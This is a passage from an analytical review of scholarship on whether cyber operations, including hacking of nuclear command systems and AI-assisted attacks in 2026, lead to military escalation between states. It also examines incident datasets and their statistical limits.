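Gartzke and Lindsay begin by observing that a state can show off its nuclear weapons without making them much less useful. Most weapons lose some of their value once the enemy knows about them and can prepare, but no defence can reliably stop every nuclear missile. The Soviet Union could therefore parade its missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph its bases. As a result, each superpower had a fairly good idea of what the other could do to it, and Gartzke and Lindsay think this helped to keep the peace. In the theory of war they use, states fight when they disagree about how a war would turn out. If both expect the same result, they can usually agree on a settlement that reflects it and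 avoid the losses that fighting would bring.

An exploit can stop working once the victim learns about it. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but defenders patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. A state that threatens to use a particular exploit has to describe it in enough detail to be believed, which also tells the victim what to fix. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem, because the victim can't credibly promise to leave the flaw unpatched. They compare it to Pearl Harbor, where Japan could not warn the United States what its attack would do because the Americans would have moved their ships.

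Suppose that Red has secretly gained the ability to block Blue's launch orders, and the two states then confront each other over an island. Blue stands firm because it believes its missiles will deter Red from going to war, while Red stands firm because it thinks the missiles may never launch. Blue would probably give up the island if it knew what Red could do. But if Red explained, Blue would repair the flaw, and if Red only hinted, Blue could dismiss the hint as a bluff. Both sides therefore keep escalating, each expecting the other to yield, even though Blue doesn't know about the intrusion and so can't have misread it.

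Discovering the intrusion changes the outcome, but not always for the better. If Blue finds it but can't repair the damage in time, Blue may make concessions or use whatever weapons still work. If Blue does repair the damage, the old balance returns, but Blue now knows that Red was trying to disarm it and will trust Red less. Blue might also mistakenly believe there was an intrusion and make concessions to a rival that has no advantage.

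The United States has apparently long been interested in this kind of operation. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents about a Cold War programme called Canopy Wing, which reportedly included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to send false orders in computer-simulated voices. Gartzke and Lindsay consider the risk greatest between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, because the stronger side is more likely to get into the other's systems unnoticed and the weaker side may rely on brinkmanship.

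Their theory requires Red to be very confident in its exploit. Acton points out that attackers can rarely test such code on the real target, and that Blue may have other ways to send a launch order. Red's leaders would be risking their cities on a tool that had never been used. Many would presumably refuse, although even moderate confidence might make them bargain harder. Gartzke and Lindsay say that hacking nuclear command systems only slightly raises a risk that is still minuscule, but they think it matters because the consequences would be so terrible.

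This argument is in tension with the previous ones. Better detection would reduce the risk from the hidden advantage that Gartzke and Lindsay fear, but it would also lead to more of the discoveries that worry Buchanan and Acton.

### The shape of the network

The wargame researcher Jacquelyn Schneider thinks that scholars keep reaching contradictory conclusions about hacking and nuclear weapons partly because they ignore how nuclear networks are built. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, asks two questions about a network. Does it depend on a few large hubs with few links between them, or on many small nodes with many alternative routes? And do conventional forces use it too? (A node here can be a sensor, a command post or a data centre.) Her answers form a two-by-two table:

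| | A few large hubs, few routes | Many small nodes, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared with conventional forces** | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| **Nuclear only** | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

A few hubs used only for nuclear forces are a tempting target because the attacker knows what it is hitting and might cripple the whole network with a small number of successful hacks. If it is confident enough of success, it may deliberately strike first with nuclear weapons, expecting little retaliation.

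If conventional forces also use those hubs, an enemy in a conventional war has an ordinary military reason to attack the hubs. The attack may also cripple the victim's nuclear forces and put pressure on the victim to escalate. Acton describes a similar scenario.

Breaking the shared network into many small nodes makes each one much less important, so losing a few does little harm. But the network becomes so complicated that neither its owner nor an attacker can predict every effect of a hack, and Schneider thinks this makes accidents more likely. The safest design has many nodes and no conventional users, but it also costs the most and is the least efficient.

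Real nuclear forces contain several of these networks. American missile warning used to rely on a few satellites that did little else. It now uses many more sensors, so hacking one achieves little, but their data goes to a few processing centres that also serve conventional forces. The posts from which leaders can order a launch are deliberately few, because more of them would make an unauthorised launch easier. Schneider considers these posts among the hardest targets to hack and the most dangerous to lose.

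She worries most about attacks that corrupt data without shutting anything down. If operators find that some of their information is false, they may stop trusting the rest. When forces are on alert and there are only minutes to decide, this distrust could lead to a launch that no leader chose.

Giving nuclear forces their own systems is the obvious solution to entanglement, but a state also needs more backups. If it separates the systems but keeps only a few hubs, it moves from the top left of the table to the bottom left, and replaces a risk of inadvertent war with a risk of deliberate attack.

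Schneider criticises other work in the field for relying on unfounded hypotheses, but her own predictions are also largely untested. They follow from general theories about networks, and the details that would confirm them are mostly secret. The table is more useful for working out how a given design could fail than for estimating how likely that failure is.

### If the danger is real, why has it not happened?

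Buchanan opens the first chapter of his book with an American U-2 spy plane that strayed into Soviet airspace during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Lindsay responds, in Nye and colleagues' roundtable, that the flight might have started a world war but didn't, and that cyber operations haven't caused inadvertent escalation either.

Buchanan replies that governments have already misread intrusions. In the 1998 case, senior American officials feared that the teenagers' hack was the prelude to a crippling attack by Saddam Hussein. Around the same time, Russian hackers were stealing large amounts of information from unclassified American networks in an operation known as Moonlight Maze. The deputy secretary of defense told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war", although the operation was espionage. So there is good evidence for the first step of the worriers' argument, in which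 a government mistakes a minor intrusion for a serious one, but there is no case of a government going to war as a result.

The lack of known cases, like the incident record the doubters cite, is weaker evidence against escalation than it seems. Confrontations between nuclear powers are rare, and both sides would try to keep intrusions into nuclear command systems secret. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), the report of a 580-player wargame, notes that no large database of cyber exploits against these systems exists. But the lack of evidence also weakens the case for escalation, and a chain of plausible steps can easily seem more probable than it is.

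False alarms during the Cold War are perhaps the closest thing to a test. An American command once mistook a training tape for a real attack, and a Soviet computer reported five incoming American missiles that did not exist. Both times, the people involved waited long enough to discover the mistake. Szarejko and Arquilla attribute this to the caution that nuclear weapons inspire, and warn that leaders may be less careful when they are considering only conventional retaliation. A false report of missiles also ends when none arrive, as Acton points out, but a suspicion that someone has sabotaged the launch system can last for the whole crisis.

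### Whether uncertainty makes leaders careful

Some scholars think that a frightened government is more likely to hold back than to attack. If a government discovers that a rival has compromised its forces, it learns that a war would go worse than it thought, which is a good reason to settle. Lindsay points out that when the Soviet Union detected American efforts to track its nuclear forces, it came to understand its disadvantage better and did not go to war. Nina Kollars, the third reviewer of Buchanan's book, adds that doubt about whether a state was behind an intrusion may discourage the victim from using force. Schneider says that, so far, people seem to have been overly cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially those involving cyber vulnerabilities.

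This is a strong reply to the idea that a leader who found malware would immediately launch missiles, but it's less convincing about smaller steps. A careful leader who fears losing control of the country's missiles might disperse them, put them on alert or let local commanders fire if communications fail. These measures protect its ability to retaliate, but they also alarm the other side or make an accident more likely. Caution doesn't help in Gartzke and Lindsay's main case, where the victim still believes its weapons work.

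Leaders may also be more careful if they know about the danger. Acton and colleagues report that people in China and Russia generally don't regard inadvertent escalation as a serious risk, and think this attitude makes such escalation more likely, because leaders who dismiss the possibility take fewer precautions in peacetime and are quicker to assume the worst in a war. Lindsay suggests that awareness of the cybersecurity dilemma may help make it less dangerous. Buchanan agrees, and says this was why he wrote his book.

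## The case that restraint depends on the political situation

Almost all the hacking that the doubters cite took place after the Cold War, when great powers rarely came close to fighting one another. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, suspect that the record looks reassuring because the period was calm. They normally side with the worriers, but they accept the doubters' explanation of the past. They argue that cyber operations ease tension in some political conditions and increase it in others, so the record is a guide only to conditions like those of that period.

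### Four effects on a crisis

Healey and Jervis describe four mechanisms and the conditions in which they expect each one to dominate.

Some who doubt that cyber operations provoke escalation argue that they can calm tensions instead. Healey and Jervis call this effect "Pressure Release" and expect it in relative peace, or when both sides strongly want to keep a conflict small. Their main example is from 2019, when Trump chose to hack Iran instead of launching air strikes that might have caused 150 casualties.

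In "Spark", the hacking itself causes the crisis when tension is growing in cyberspace over things that states consider vital. Russia and the United States partly followed this pattern. According to American intelligence agencies, Vladimir Putin believed that the United States was behind the release of the Panama Papers, a leak of embarrassing financial records. This belief contributed to his decision to interfere in the 2016 American election, and US hackers later disrupted the main Russian "troll farm", which spread propaganda online. Each government could see its own actions as retaliation. The exchange never became a military crisis, so it shows how a spiral can start, but not that one ends in war.

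Healey and Jervis's "Pull Out the Big Guns" scenario starts with a crisis over something other than hacking, such as territory. A government that expects war will use exploits it had been saving, accept a higher chance that they fail, and worry less about losing access. Its target will also be less willing to leave the hack unanswered. Healey and Jervis had no past example of this, but Healey and Singh later cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as evidence that states don't always want to keep their hacking below the level of armed conflict.

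The "Escalation Inversion" applies when war already seems likely. Cyber attacks work best as a surprise, and an exploit may stop working at any time, so each side is tempted to strike first, which can start the war. Healey and Jervis also cite Pearl Harbor, where Japan had torpedoes that worked in shallow water and the United States didn't know about them. Jim Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, calls the incentives to open a war with a major attack in cyberspace and outer space "enormous". Hacking is milder than bombing, which helps in peacetime but adds to the danger here, because a leader who would not dare to bomb a rival's command post might hack it, expecting the rival to tolerate it.

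Recent wars support this last argument's claim that states hack early, but they can't show whether the temptation to do so makes war more likely, since one side had already decided to fight. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Cyber Wars That Weren't* concludes from the timing of cyber attacks that Russia, Hamas and Israel all included them in their war plans. The attacks caused only tactical disruption and no escalation.

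The historian Lawrence Freedman doubts that a surprise cyber attack would achieve much, because hackers can't occupy territory and the victim could respond with ordinary military force. Healey and Jervis reply that leaders seem to believe such an attack would work, and that this belief is enough to tempt them. That may be true, but leaders should become less tempted as they see cyber attacks fall short of expectations in one war after another.

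### Amplifiers and dampeners

Healey and Singh restate the argument using terms from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how systems respond to disturbances. A dampener pushes the system back towards where it started, while an amplifier makes the disturbance bigger. When a driver swerves, for example, good tyres are a dampener and ice is an amplifier. The mechanisms the doubters cite, such as unwritten limits and slow preparation, are dampeners.

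One amplifier is the creation of dozens of military cyber commands, which have to justify their budgets and can do so by hacking rivals. The rivals then expand their own commands. Another amplifier is secrecy, because an attack that shocks the victim may be a proportionate reply to an operation that hardly anyone in the victim's own government knows about. About 1.2 million people in the US government hold a top-secret clearance, but Healey and Jervis think that only a few dozen know everything the United States and a particular rival are doing to each other.

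Healey and Singh think that two properties of the whole system matter most. The first is gain, the size of a response relative to whatever provoked it. Suppose researchers could score the severity of every operation, and each reply were half as severe as the operation before it. An operation of severity 1 would bring replies of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the exchange would die out with a total severity of 2. If each reply were 90% as severe as the operation before it, the total would be 10. If each were 10% more severe than the operation before it, the exchange would never die out, and the tenth reply would be about 2.6 times as severe as the original operation.

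The second property is lag, the time before a response becomes visible. If Red hacks Blue in spring and Blue replies in autumn, Red may mistake the reply for an unprovoked attack and retaliate. Until it sees a response, Red also can't tell whether it has gone too far. Healey and Singh expect war to be most likely when lags are long and gain is high.

They conclude that gain has so far been high inside cyberspace and low outside it, so hacking has become steadily more intense without leading to military force. Healey and Jervis had supported the first claim by comparing four years, each a decade apart. The Pentagon's central cyber force had nobody in 1988, 25 people in 1998, 900 by 2011 and at least 6,200 by 2018. Incidents also became more serious, and operations that had seemed risky 20 years earlier had become routine.

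Healey and Jervis use the example of stolen campaign emails to answer the objection that hacking may simply have grown along with the number of computers. Foreign hackers broke into both the Obama and the McCain campaigns in 2008 and kept what they found to themselves. In 2016 Russia used similar techniques but published the emails. This is a convincing example of a state becoming bolder with old technology, though it is only one example. The staffing figures are weaker evidence, because a large cyber command may spend most of its time on defence.

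### What would make the theory testable

Healey and Jervis say that almost no research in the field measures which actions lead to which responses. But they consider a steady upward trend enough to count as escalation, whereas Martin Libicki, another scholar of cyber conflict, requires that one operation be a response to another. You can't measure the gain from a trend alone, because gain compares a response with its cause. Red and Blue might hack more every year merely because there was more to steal, without either ever responding to the other.

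A better test would first classify each month of a rivalry as calm or crisis, using signs unrelated to hacking, such as troop movements and ultimatums. Researchers would then score the severity of each operation and each reply on the same scale and record the dates. If Healey and Jervis are right, operations of similar severity should draw harsher replies in a crisis than in calm months. Crises with hacking should also turn violent more often than equally serious crises without it. Comparing them with calm months would prove little, since force is more common in any crisis. If neither difference appeared in a reasonably large sample, that would be substantial evidence against the theory.

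Secrecy would make it hard to tell which cyber attacks are retaliation. In 2018 Trump reportedly gave the CIA more freedom to carry out cyber attacks on Iran and to hack and leak material from Iran and Russia. Any Iranian or Russian attack since then might have been a response to a CIA operation, but a researcher who didn't know about the operation would record the attack as unprovoked.

Healey and Neil Jenkins have proposed a simpler check on persistent engagement, Cyber Command's strategy since 2018. If the strategy works as its supporters expect, rivals should hack much less. If they hack much more, the strategy may be provoking them, though hacking might also have become easier for unrelated reasons. In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, Healey and Snyder (2026) write that the strategy may burden rivals but is unlikely to bring long-term stability.

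### AI-assisted hacking in autumn 2026

Hacking became easier in 2026. Artex is a free tool, built for testing an organisation's own defences, in which a language model carries out most stages of an intrusion. Attackers have used it since at least August. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining tools like Artex with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said that the weaknesses attackers exploited were not new, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

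On 5 December the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that automated campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. The Trump administration has ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI named no culprits.

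If gain were high enough, we might expect a push of this size to set off a crisis. But these warnings cover criminals as well as states, and a rise in ordinary crime is weak evidence about relations between governments. Individual cases are more useful. Sabin's *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (2026), written for the news site Axios, describes several. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) relays a New York Times report on another.

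| Case | Suspected culprit | Purpose | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 200 organisations in 14 countries targeted within 11 days | Vapor Panda, a China-linked group | Espionage | Artex and two AI models automated much of the work |
| Breaches of an unclassified system used by the CIA and of an FBI crime database | China-linked hackers | Probably espionage | Officials think the hackers probably used Artex |
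| Record theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance | North Korea | Money | Hackers probably used automation to move the funds |
| Tampering with refrigeration at dozens of European grocery stores in one night | Disputed: perhaps Russia or Iran | Sabotage | No clear evidence of any |

The Binance theft is both a crime and a state operation, so even careful sorting leaves some cases that fit both categories. The refrigeration attacks came closest to the kind of harm that might provoke a government, because they spoiled food and affected French blood banks. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, suspects a state posing as a criminal group and considers Russia a reasonable first suspect. But the culprit and any link to AI remain uncertain.

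Neither the FBI nor Axios describes a military response to any of these operations, and neither does *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post about the intrusions into American agencies. A government could have retaliated in secret, though, or may still be deciding what to do. With that caveat, the episode fits both Pressure Release and the doubters' view that states treat hacking as spying. It is also slight evidence against the idea that a large increase in hacking is enough to cause a crisis.

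It is only a partial test because most of the known state operations were espionage, and none of these accounts describes the Chinese intrusions as happening during a military confrontation. Healey and Jervis would expect restraint in those circumstances. Their more alarming predictions are about the same tools being used while American and Chinese ships are firing on each other.

In November, the FBI happened to publish its first warning about Artex just as outages were hitting Microsoft 365, and American air traffic control and several large banks soon had trouble too. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that officials had linked none of the outages to the tool and that several had technical causes. Officials had time to wait for an explanation, but if a war had seemed about to start, they might have taken the same failures for its opening attack.

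### What speed changes

Faster hacking weakens one of the doubters' main arguments, that cyber attacks take too long to prepare. Sabin reports that Google researchers found one China-linked group using automated tools got deep into a victim's network in as little as 15 minutes. But sabotage also requires long reconnaissance inside the network, and the cases from autumn 2026 don't show AI speeding that up.

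Investigations may not speed up to match. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) reports that AI has removed the skill advantage that once set state hackers apart. Investigators therefore have less reason to attribute a sophisticated intrusion to a government, and may need longer to name a culprit.

Schneider thinks that the time spent investigating an intrusion calms officials down, while Healey and Singh consider the delay dangerous. Both can be right, because the delay gives the victim time to think but also leaves the attacker unaware that it has crossed a line. With automated tools, the attacker could break into hundreds more networks before the victim responded to the first intrusion.

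Defenders may also remove the delay on their own side by automating their response. The FBI advises organisations to let software disable stolen passwords and isolate infected machines automatically, and to have people review the decisions afterwards. This should not provoke anyone, since it affects only the defender's own systems. Software that automatically hacked back, which the FBI doesn't recommend, would be much more dangerous because it could attack the wrong country before anyone had checked.

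More hacking also changes what a discovery means. In the earlier example of malware in Blue's missile-warning network during a crisis, Blue's analysts had a 20% chance of finding some even if Red was not preparing an attack, and they concluded that an attack was 25% likely. Suppose cheap tools raise that 20% to 40% and nothing else changes:

(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 14%

Each intrusion Blue discovers should now worry it less, but Blue will discover more of them. Officials who keep reacting as they did when intrusions were rarer will have more false alarms. The NCSC says current tools are noisy and easy to detect. If later tools are stealthier, Blue will have fewer false alarms but will be more exposed to the hidden advantage that Gartzke and Lindsay fear.

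AI helps defenders too. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that maintainers of the widely used Linux operating system fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in one month. David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, still expects attackers to benefit more in the short term. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 more about the character of cyber conflict. It finds the subject too complex for a simple answer.

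### Whether the theory predicts anything

Healey and Jervis argue that hacking can either calm a crisis or inflame it, so they could claim to be right whatever happens unless people can tell beforehand which to expect. They don't always make that possible. They expect Pressure Release in peacetime, but also whenever both sides strongly want to limit a conflict. In the 2019 confrontation with Iran, Trump came within minutes of bombing, yet the case counts as Pressure Release because neither side wanted a war. If the main evidence that they wanted to avoid war is that they avoided it, no peaceful outcome could count against the theory.

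Spark has a similar problem. It depends on tension between states in cyberspace, which has existed for decades and, by Healey and Jervis's own account, has kept growing. They suggest that cyber conflict may be stable only because it hasn't yet reached a tipping point. That is possible, but unless somebody specifies where the tipping point is, a year without escalation can't count as evidence against the idea.

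The Escalation Inversion is easier to test, because observers can usually recognise an acute crisis while it is happening. It would be much less convincing if, in several such crises, both sides had good options for a surprise cyber attack and neither used them, or one side attacked and the other did not respond more harshly.

The warning against relying on the past doesn't depend on any of the four mechanisms, and some doubters of escalation limit their claims in a similar way. Fischerkeller and Harknett apply their theory of agreed competition only to competition short of armed conflict. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the period just before a war, when leaders may wrongly believe they have no choice.

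## What datasets of real incidents show

Some people doubt that hacking provokes escalation and others worry that it does. Both groups largely agree that governments have almost never answered hacking with military force, but they disagree about why. Hacking may be a safe way for states to compete, or states may have avoided the kinds that would be dangerous. To tell which explanation is right, we need to know what researchers counted as an incident and as a response.

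### How researchers build the main dataset

Much of the doubters' evidence comes from the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset (DCID), which grew out of work that the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness began in 2010. They explain their coding rules in *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data* (2018). They take their pairs of rival states, such as India and Pakistan, from two existing lists. They include an operation only if a government carried it out or approved it, and only if the target was a government body or a private organisation of national importance, such as a power company, a defence contractor or a major news outlet. At least two sources, usually intelligence reports or technical reports from security companies, must support blaming a state. They wait a year before coding an incident because attribution can take months.

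An incident is a single operation with a specific aim, however many computers it affects. Stuxnet counts as one incident within a larger "dispute", the American campaign against Iran known as Olympic Games, which also includes the spying programs Duqu and Flame.

Researchers classify each incident as espionage, disruption (such as taking down a website) or degradation (damaging or destroying the target's systems). They also score its severity from 1, for probing a network, to 10, for directly causing mass deaths.

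Version 2.0, which Maness, Valeriano and three colleagues described in a 2022 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, contains 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. Of these, 61% were espionage, 28% disruption and 11% degradation. Only a few score 5 or 6, and none scores higher. Another 115 score 4, more than twice as many as in the previous version, although the total number of incidents grew by only 63%. The known record has therefore become somewhat more serious, either because states grew bolder or because the researchers found more of their operations.

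The severity score reflects the harm an operation did, which may differ from the harm the victim feared. Red's hackers spent eight months within reach of Blue's circuit breakers and touched nothing. The DCID would probably record this as espionage. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* treats the discovery of such an intrusion as a possible reason for a government to use force.

### Retaliation within a year

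In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen counted responses in version 1.5 of the DCID, which covers 2000 to 2016. Victims hacked back within a year after 89 of the 272 operations (33%). In 54 of those cases, the retaliation was minor, such as defacing a website. Most of the other 35 were American counterattacks on Russian and Chinese hackers who had repeatedly broken into American networks. Replies were usually no more severe than the original operation, and none scored above 6 for severity.

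These figures cover only hacking, so the 33% measures how often hacking led to more hacking. Airstrikes, sanctions or indictments in response would not change it. The claim that hacking doesn't lead to force rests on separate searches of the historical record, such as the Lonergans'.

A one-year window may also include coincidences. Suppose Blue hacks Red once every two years on average, and never in retaliation. There is still about a 39% chance that Blue will hack Red at least once in the year after any given Red operation. Unless the coders have good evidence that a particular hack was a reply, a rate of 33% could mean very little retaliation.

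Valeriano and Jensen set a demanding test for escalation. If cyber operations were escalatory, they write, most should draw retaliation within a year, and the retaliation should be more severe than the original operation. Their data are good evidence against the idea that hacking normally leads to escalation, but this test doesn't rule out a small chance of a disastrous response.

### Hacking and violence in the same data

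Valeriano and Maness's first study of rivals, published in 2014, covered 2001 to 2011. They found cyber conflict in only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states. Their 2016 study examined how cyber conflict affects relations between states. Across this work, they found that hacking was becoming more frequent but stayed mild, and that it usually accompanied older disputes, often over territory.

Disputes between states should make hacking look more dangerous than it is. Two states that dispute a border are more likely both to hack each other and to shoot at each other, so hacking and fighting would tend to occur together even if neither caused the other. This makes it more striking that researchers find so little sign of escalation.

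Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov (2019) compared the timing of 1,841 cyber events in Ukraine between 2013 and 2016 with events on the battlefield. According to Valeriano and Maness's summary, conventional attacks brought reprisals, but hacking had no discernible effect on the fighting. Kostyuk and Zhukov found much the same in Syria. Because their method detected reprisals for conventional attacks, we can be more confident that it would have detected a large effect of hacking. The study is good evidence that low-level hacking adds little to a war. It has much less bearing on whether a severe hack could start one, because the two sides were already fighting.

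The Lonergans' chapter *Patterns of Escalation in Cyberspace* (2023) covers fewer countries in more detail, combining incidents from several databases with case studies of American rivalries with China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. They deliberately chose cases where escalation seemed most likely, which is a tougher test than averaging over all rivals. The Chinese and Russian cases gave little support to the idea that espionage creates a security dilemma. The United States was more willing to use cyber operations against Iran and North Korea, which are weaker, but the Lonergans judge that none of this activity could reasonably count as escalatory. Officials in Tehran or Pyongyang may have seen it differently. All four cases involve the United States, whose behaviour may not be typical.

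Clipea (2026), in *Visualizing Hybrid Threat Dynamics*, summarises a network analysis of rivals between 2000 and 2014, which joined the DCID to a database of physical hostility ranging from shows of force to open fighting. Its conclusion was that states rarely combine hacking with physical hostility. Whether that holds depends on which of the two groups the overlap is measured against. There were 110 cases of one state being physically hostile to a particular rival, and 42 of one state hacking a particular rival. About 35 cases appear in both groups, which is about a third of the physical hostility cases but five in six of the hacking cases.

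The overlap doesn't show that hacking led to violence, because the analysis didn't account for the order of events. A hack in 2003 and a border clash in 2013 would count as a combination.

### Newer data from Europe

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), led by Heidelberg University, covers more recent years and a wider range of attackers, including criminals and activists. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* lists 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024.

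Clipea compared 2,250 EuRepoC incidents with about 1.5 million events in ACLED, a database of battles, attacks on civilians and protests, month by month from January 2020 to April 2025. Worldwide, months with more hacking tended to have more physical events, with a correlation of 0.59 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But within the countries that hackers targeted most, the correlation was close to zero (0.04 for Ukraine and 0.01 for Russia) or slightly negative (the United States). Clipea suggests that the worldwide correlation may partly reflect two series that both happened to rise over the period. ACLED also records a lot of domestic unrest that has nothing to do with foreign rivals, such as protests in Germany.

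Even a strong correlation between hacking and war could mean that war causes hacking. In 2026, for example, hacking increased after the United States and its partners began military operations against Iran on 28 February. EuRepoC's *Cyber Conflict Briefing* (2026) for the first quarter found no measurable change in the number of operations against the United States. But according to Zettl-Schabath, Rottinger and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Conflict Briefing*, attacks on American critical infrastructure increased in the second quarter, and Iran became the country to which investigators attributed the most incidents, with 13.

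The number of recorded cyber operations has fallen recently. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026) counts 480 operations outside the European Union in 2025, down from 583 in 2024, and the number inside it also fell. EuRepoC then added 187 operations worldwide in the first quarter of 2026 and 162 in the second. These figures end before the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026. Comparisons over longer periods are less reliable because EuRepoC began to include more attacks on critical infrastructure in 2023, which accounts for part of the higher counts since then (Bund, Rottinger and Zettl-Schabath, 2025, *Cyber Conflict Briefing*).

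### What 433 quiet incidents can rule out

Suppose that none of the 433 incidents in the DCID provoked a military response. How high could the risk still be? If each incident has the same independent chance *p* of provoking one, the chance that *n* incidents all pass quietly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a value of *p* as ruled out if it would make the observed record less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives is the solution of:

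(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

For the DCID, this upper limit is 3 ÷ 433, or about 0.7%, so the true risk per incident could be anywhere from zero to roughly 1 in 144. If one case were found to have provoked force, the limit would rise to about 1.1%.

The DCID averages about 21 incidents a year, so an upper limit of 0.7% per incident is consistent with a military response every seven years. Adding more incidents from the same period barely lowers the limit on yearly risk. If none of EuRepoC's 3,416 incidents provoked force, the limit per incident would fall to 0.09%, but those incidents cover 25 years, so the record would still be consistent with a military response about every eight years. Splitting every incident into ten smaller ones would also divide the risk per incident by ten, but the yearly risk would stay the same.

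The limit also assumes that every incident is equally risky, which is clearly false. If severe operations carry a different risk, we have to estimate it from severe operations alone, and there are few of them:

| Incidents in DCID 2.0 | Number | Upper limit on the risk of a military response |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 433 | 0.7% |
| Severity 4 | 115 | 2.6% |
| Degradation | About 46 | 6% |
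| Severity 5 or 6 | A few (suppose 10) | 26% |
| Severity 7 or higher | 0 | None |

With ten severe incidents and no military response, the risk of such a response could still be 1 in 4. The DCID sets no limit on that risk for operations that cause deaths and lasting national damage. Any claim that such operations are safe must rest on theory or other kinds of evidence.

The incidents also aren't independent of one another. China's operations against the United States in one year and the next take place between the same governments, with the same nuclear weapons and often the same leaders. If Washington has decided not to use force over espionage, the fiftieth theft of documents adds little evidence to the first forty-nine.

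Survey statisticians correct for this by working out an effective sample size. Suppose the 433 incidents fall evenly into 30 rivalries, about 14 in each, and that outcomes within a rivalry have a correlation of 0.5. The formula divides the sample by 1 plus the correlation times one less than the group size:

433 ÷ (1 + 0.5 × 13.4) ≈ 56

The 433 incidents then count as only about 56 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.7% to about 5%. The 0.5 is a guess, and no one can estimate the real figure from these incidents because they all had the same outcome.

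We can be fairly sure that espionage and brief disruption between today's rivals seldom lead to the use of force. The record supports that conclusion less well as operations become more severe.

### Operations that nobody recorded

The share of cyber operations that provoke force is probably even lower than the datasets show, because they leave out intrusions that victims never noticed or kept quiet about. A victim can't retaliate for an intrusion it never notices, and one that notices but keeps quiet has usually chosen not to retaliate openly.

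Secrecy can also hide the reason for a military action. Suppose a government finds an intruder in its missile-warning network and bombs the base where it thinks the intruder works. It might give another reason for the attack to avoid revealing the breach. Researchers would then record an air strike with no hack before it. Such cases may not exist, but researchers can't rule them out using public datasets.

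Valeriano and Maness answer the objection that most hacking is hidden by arguing that what eventually becomes public is a representative sample. Leaks do reveal more over time, as do security companies that want to advertise their skill. But those companies mostly see their customers' networks, and governments choose what to declassify, so the operations that become public may differ from those that stay secret.

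The datasets' inclusion rules can also leave out alarming incidents. The DCID requires a confident attribution to a state, but investigators had attributed only about 56% of the incidents that EuRepoC recorded in the second quarter of 2026. The DCID would omit a hack with no clear culprit, although Lin and Acton both worry that the victim of such a hack might blame the wrong state. EuRepoC's 2023 codebook restricts the inclusion of foiled operations, but an attack on a power grid that engineers stop at the last minute might frighten a government more than a successful theft of emails.

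### Operations chosen because they looked safe

Datasets of real incidents are subject to a selection effect, because governments choose which operations to carry out and presumably avoid those they expect to start a war. A low rate of escalation in the data would therefore not show that the operations they avoided would not have escalated.

Suppose a mild operation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of provoking force and a severe one has a 1 in 10 chance. If states carry out 433 mild operations and no severe ones, there is a 96% chance that none of them will provoke force. The record would look the same if severe operations had no chance of provoking force.

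Some evidence suggests that states do choose in this way. A 2014 study by Mauslein, cited by Valeriano and Maness, found that rivals were less likely to engage in cyber conflict, and attributed this to the risk of escalation. But attackers may also hold back for other reasons, such as protecting a source of intelligence or, as Valeriano and Jensen add in *De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology*, saving their best tools for another rival. If reasons like these matter most, severe operations could be rare without being especially likely to provoke escalation. The incident data can't separate the two explanations, because severe operations would be rare under both.

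The selection effect matters little for a forecast that assumes states will continue to choose as they have, but much more for an argument that the record shows a bolder policy would be safe. In their paper for the Cato Institute, Valeriano and Jensen found restraint in the data up to 2016, but still warned that the Trump administration's more aggressive policy could lead to inadvertent escalation.

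By Erica Lonergan's account, the United States had evidently been able to act somewhat more boldly without provoking a war four years later, at least in the conditions of those years. A government choosing its targets during a war scare, with less time and worse information, may be worse at judging which operations would provoke one.

### Victims who are afraid to retaliate

A victim may want to respond with force but decide not to because it fears what the attacker would do next. In that case, the restraint in the record would be evidence of successful deterrence, and hacking might be as provocative as those worried about escalation think.

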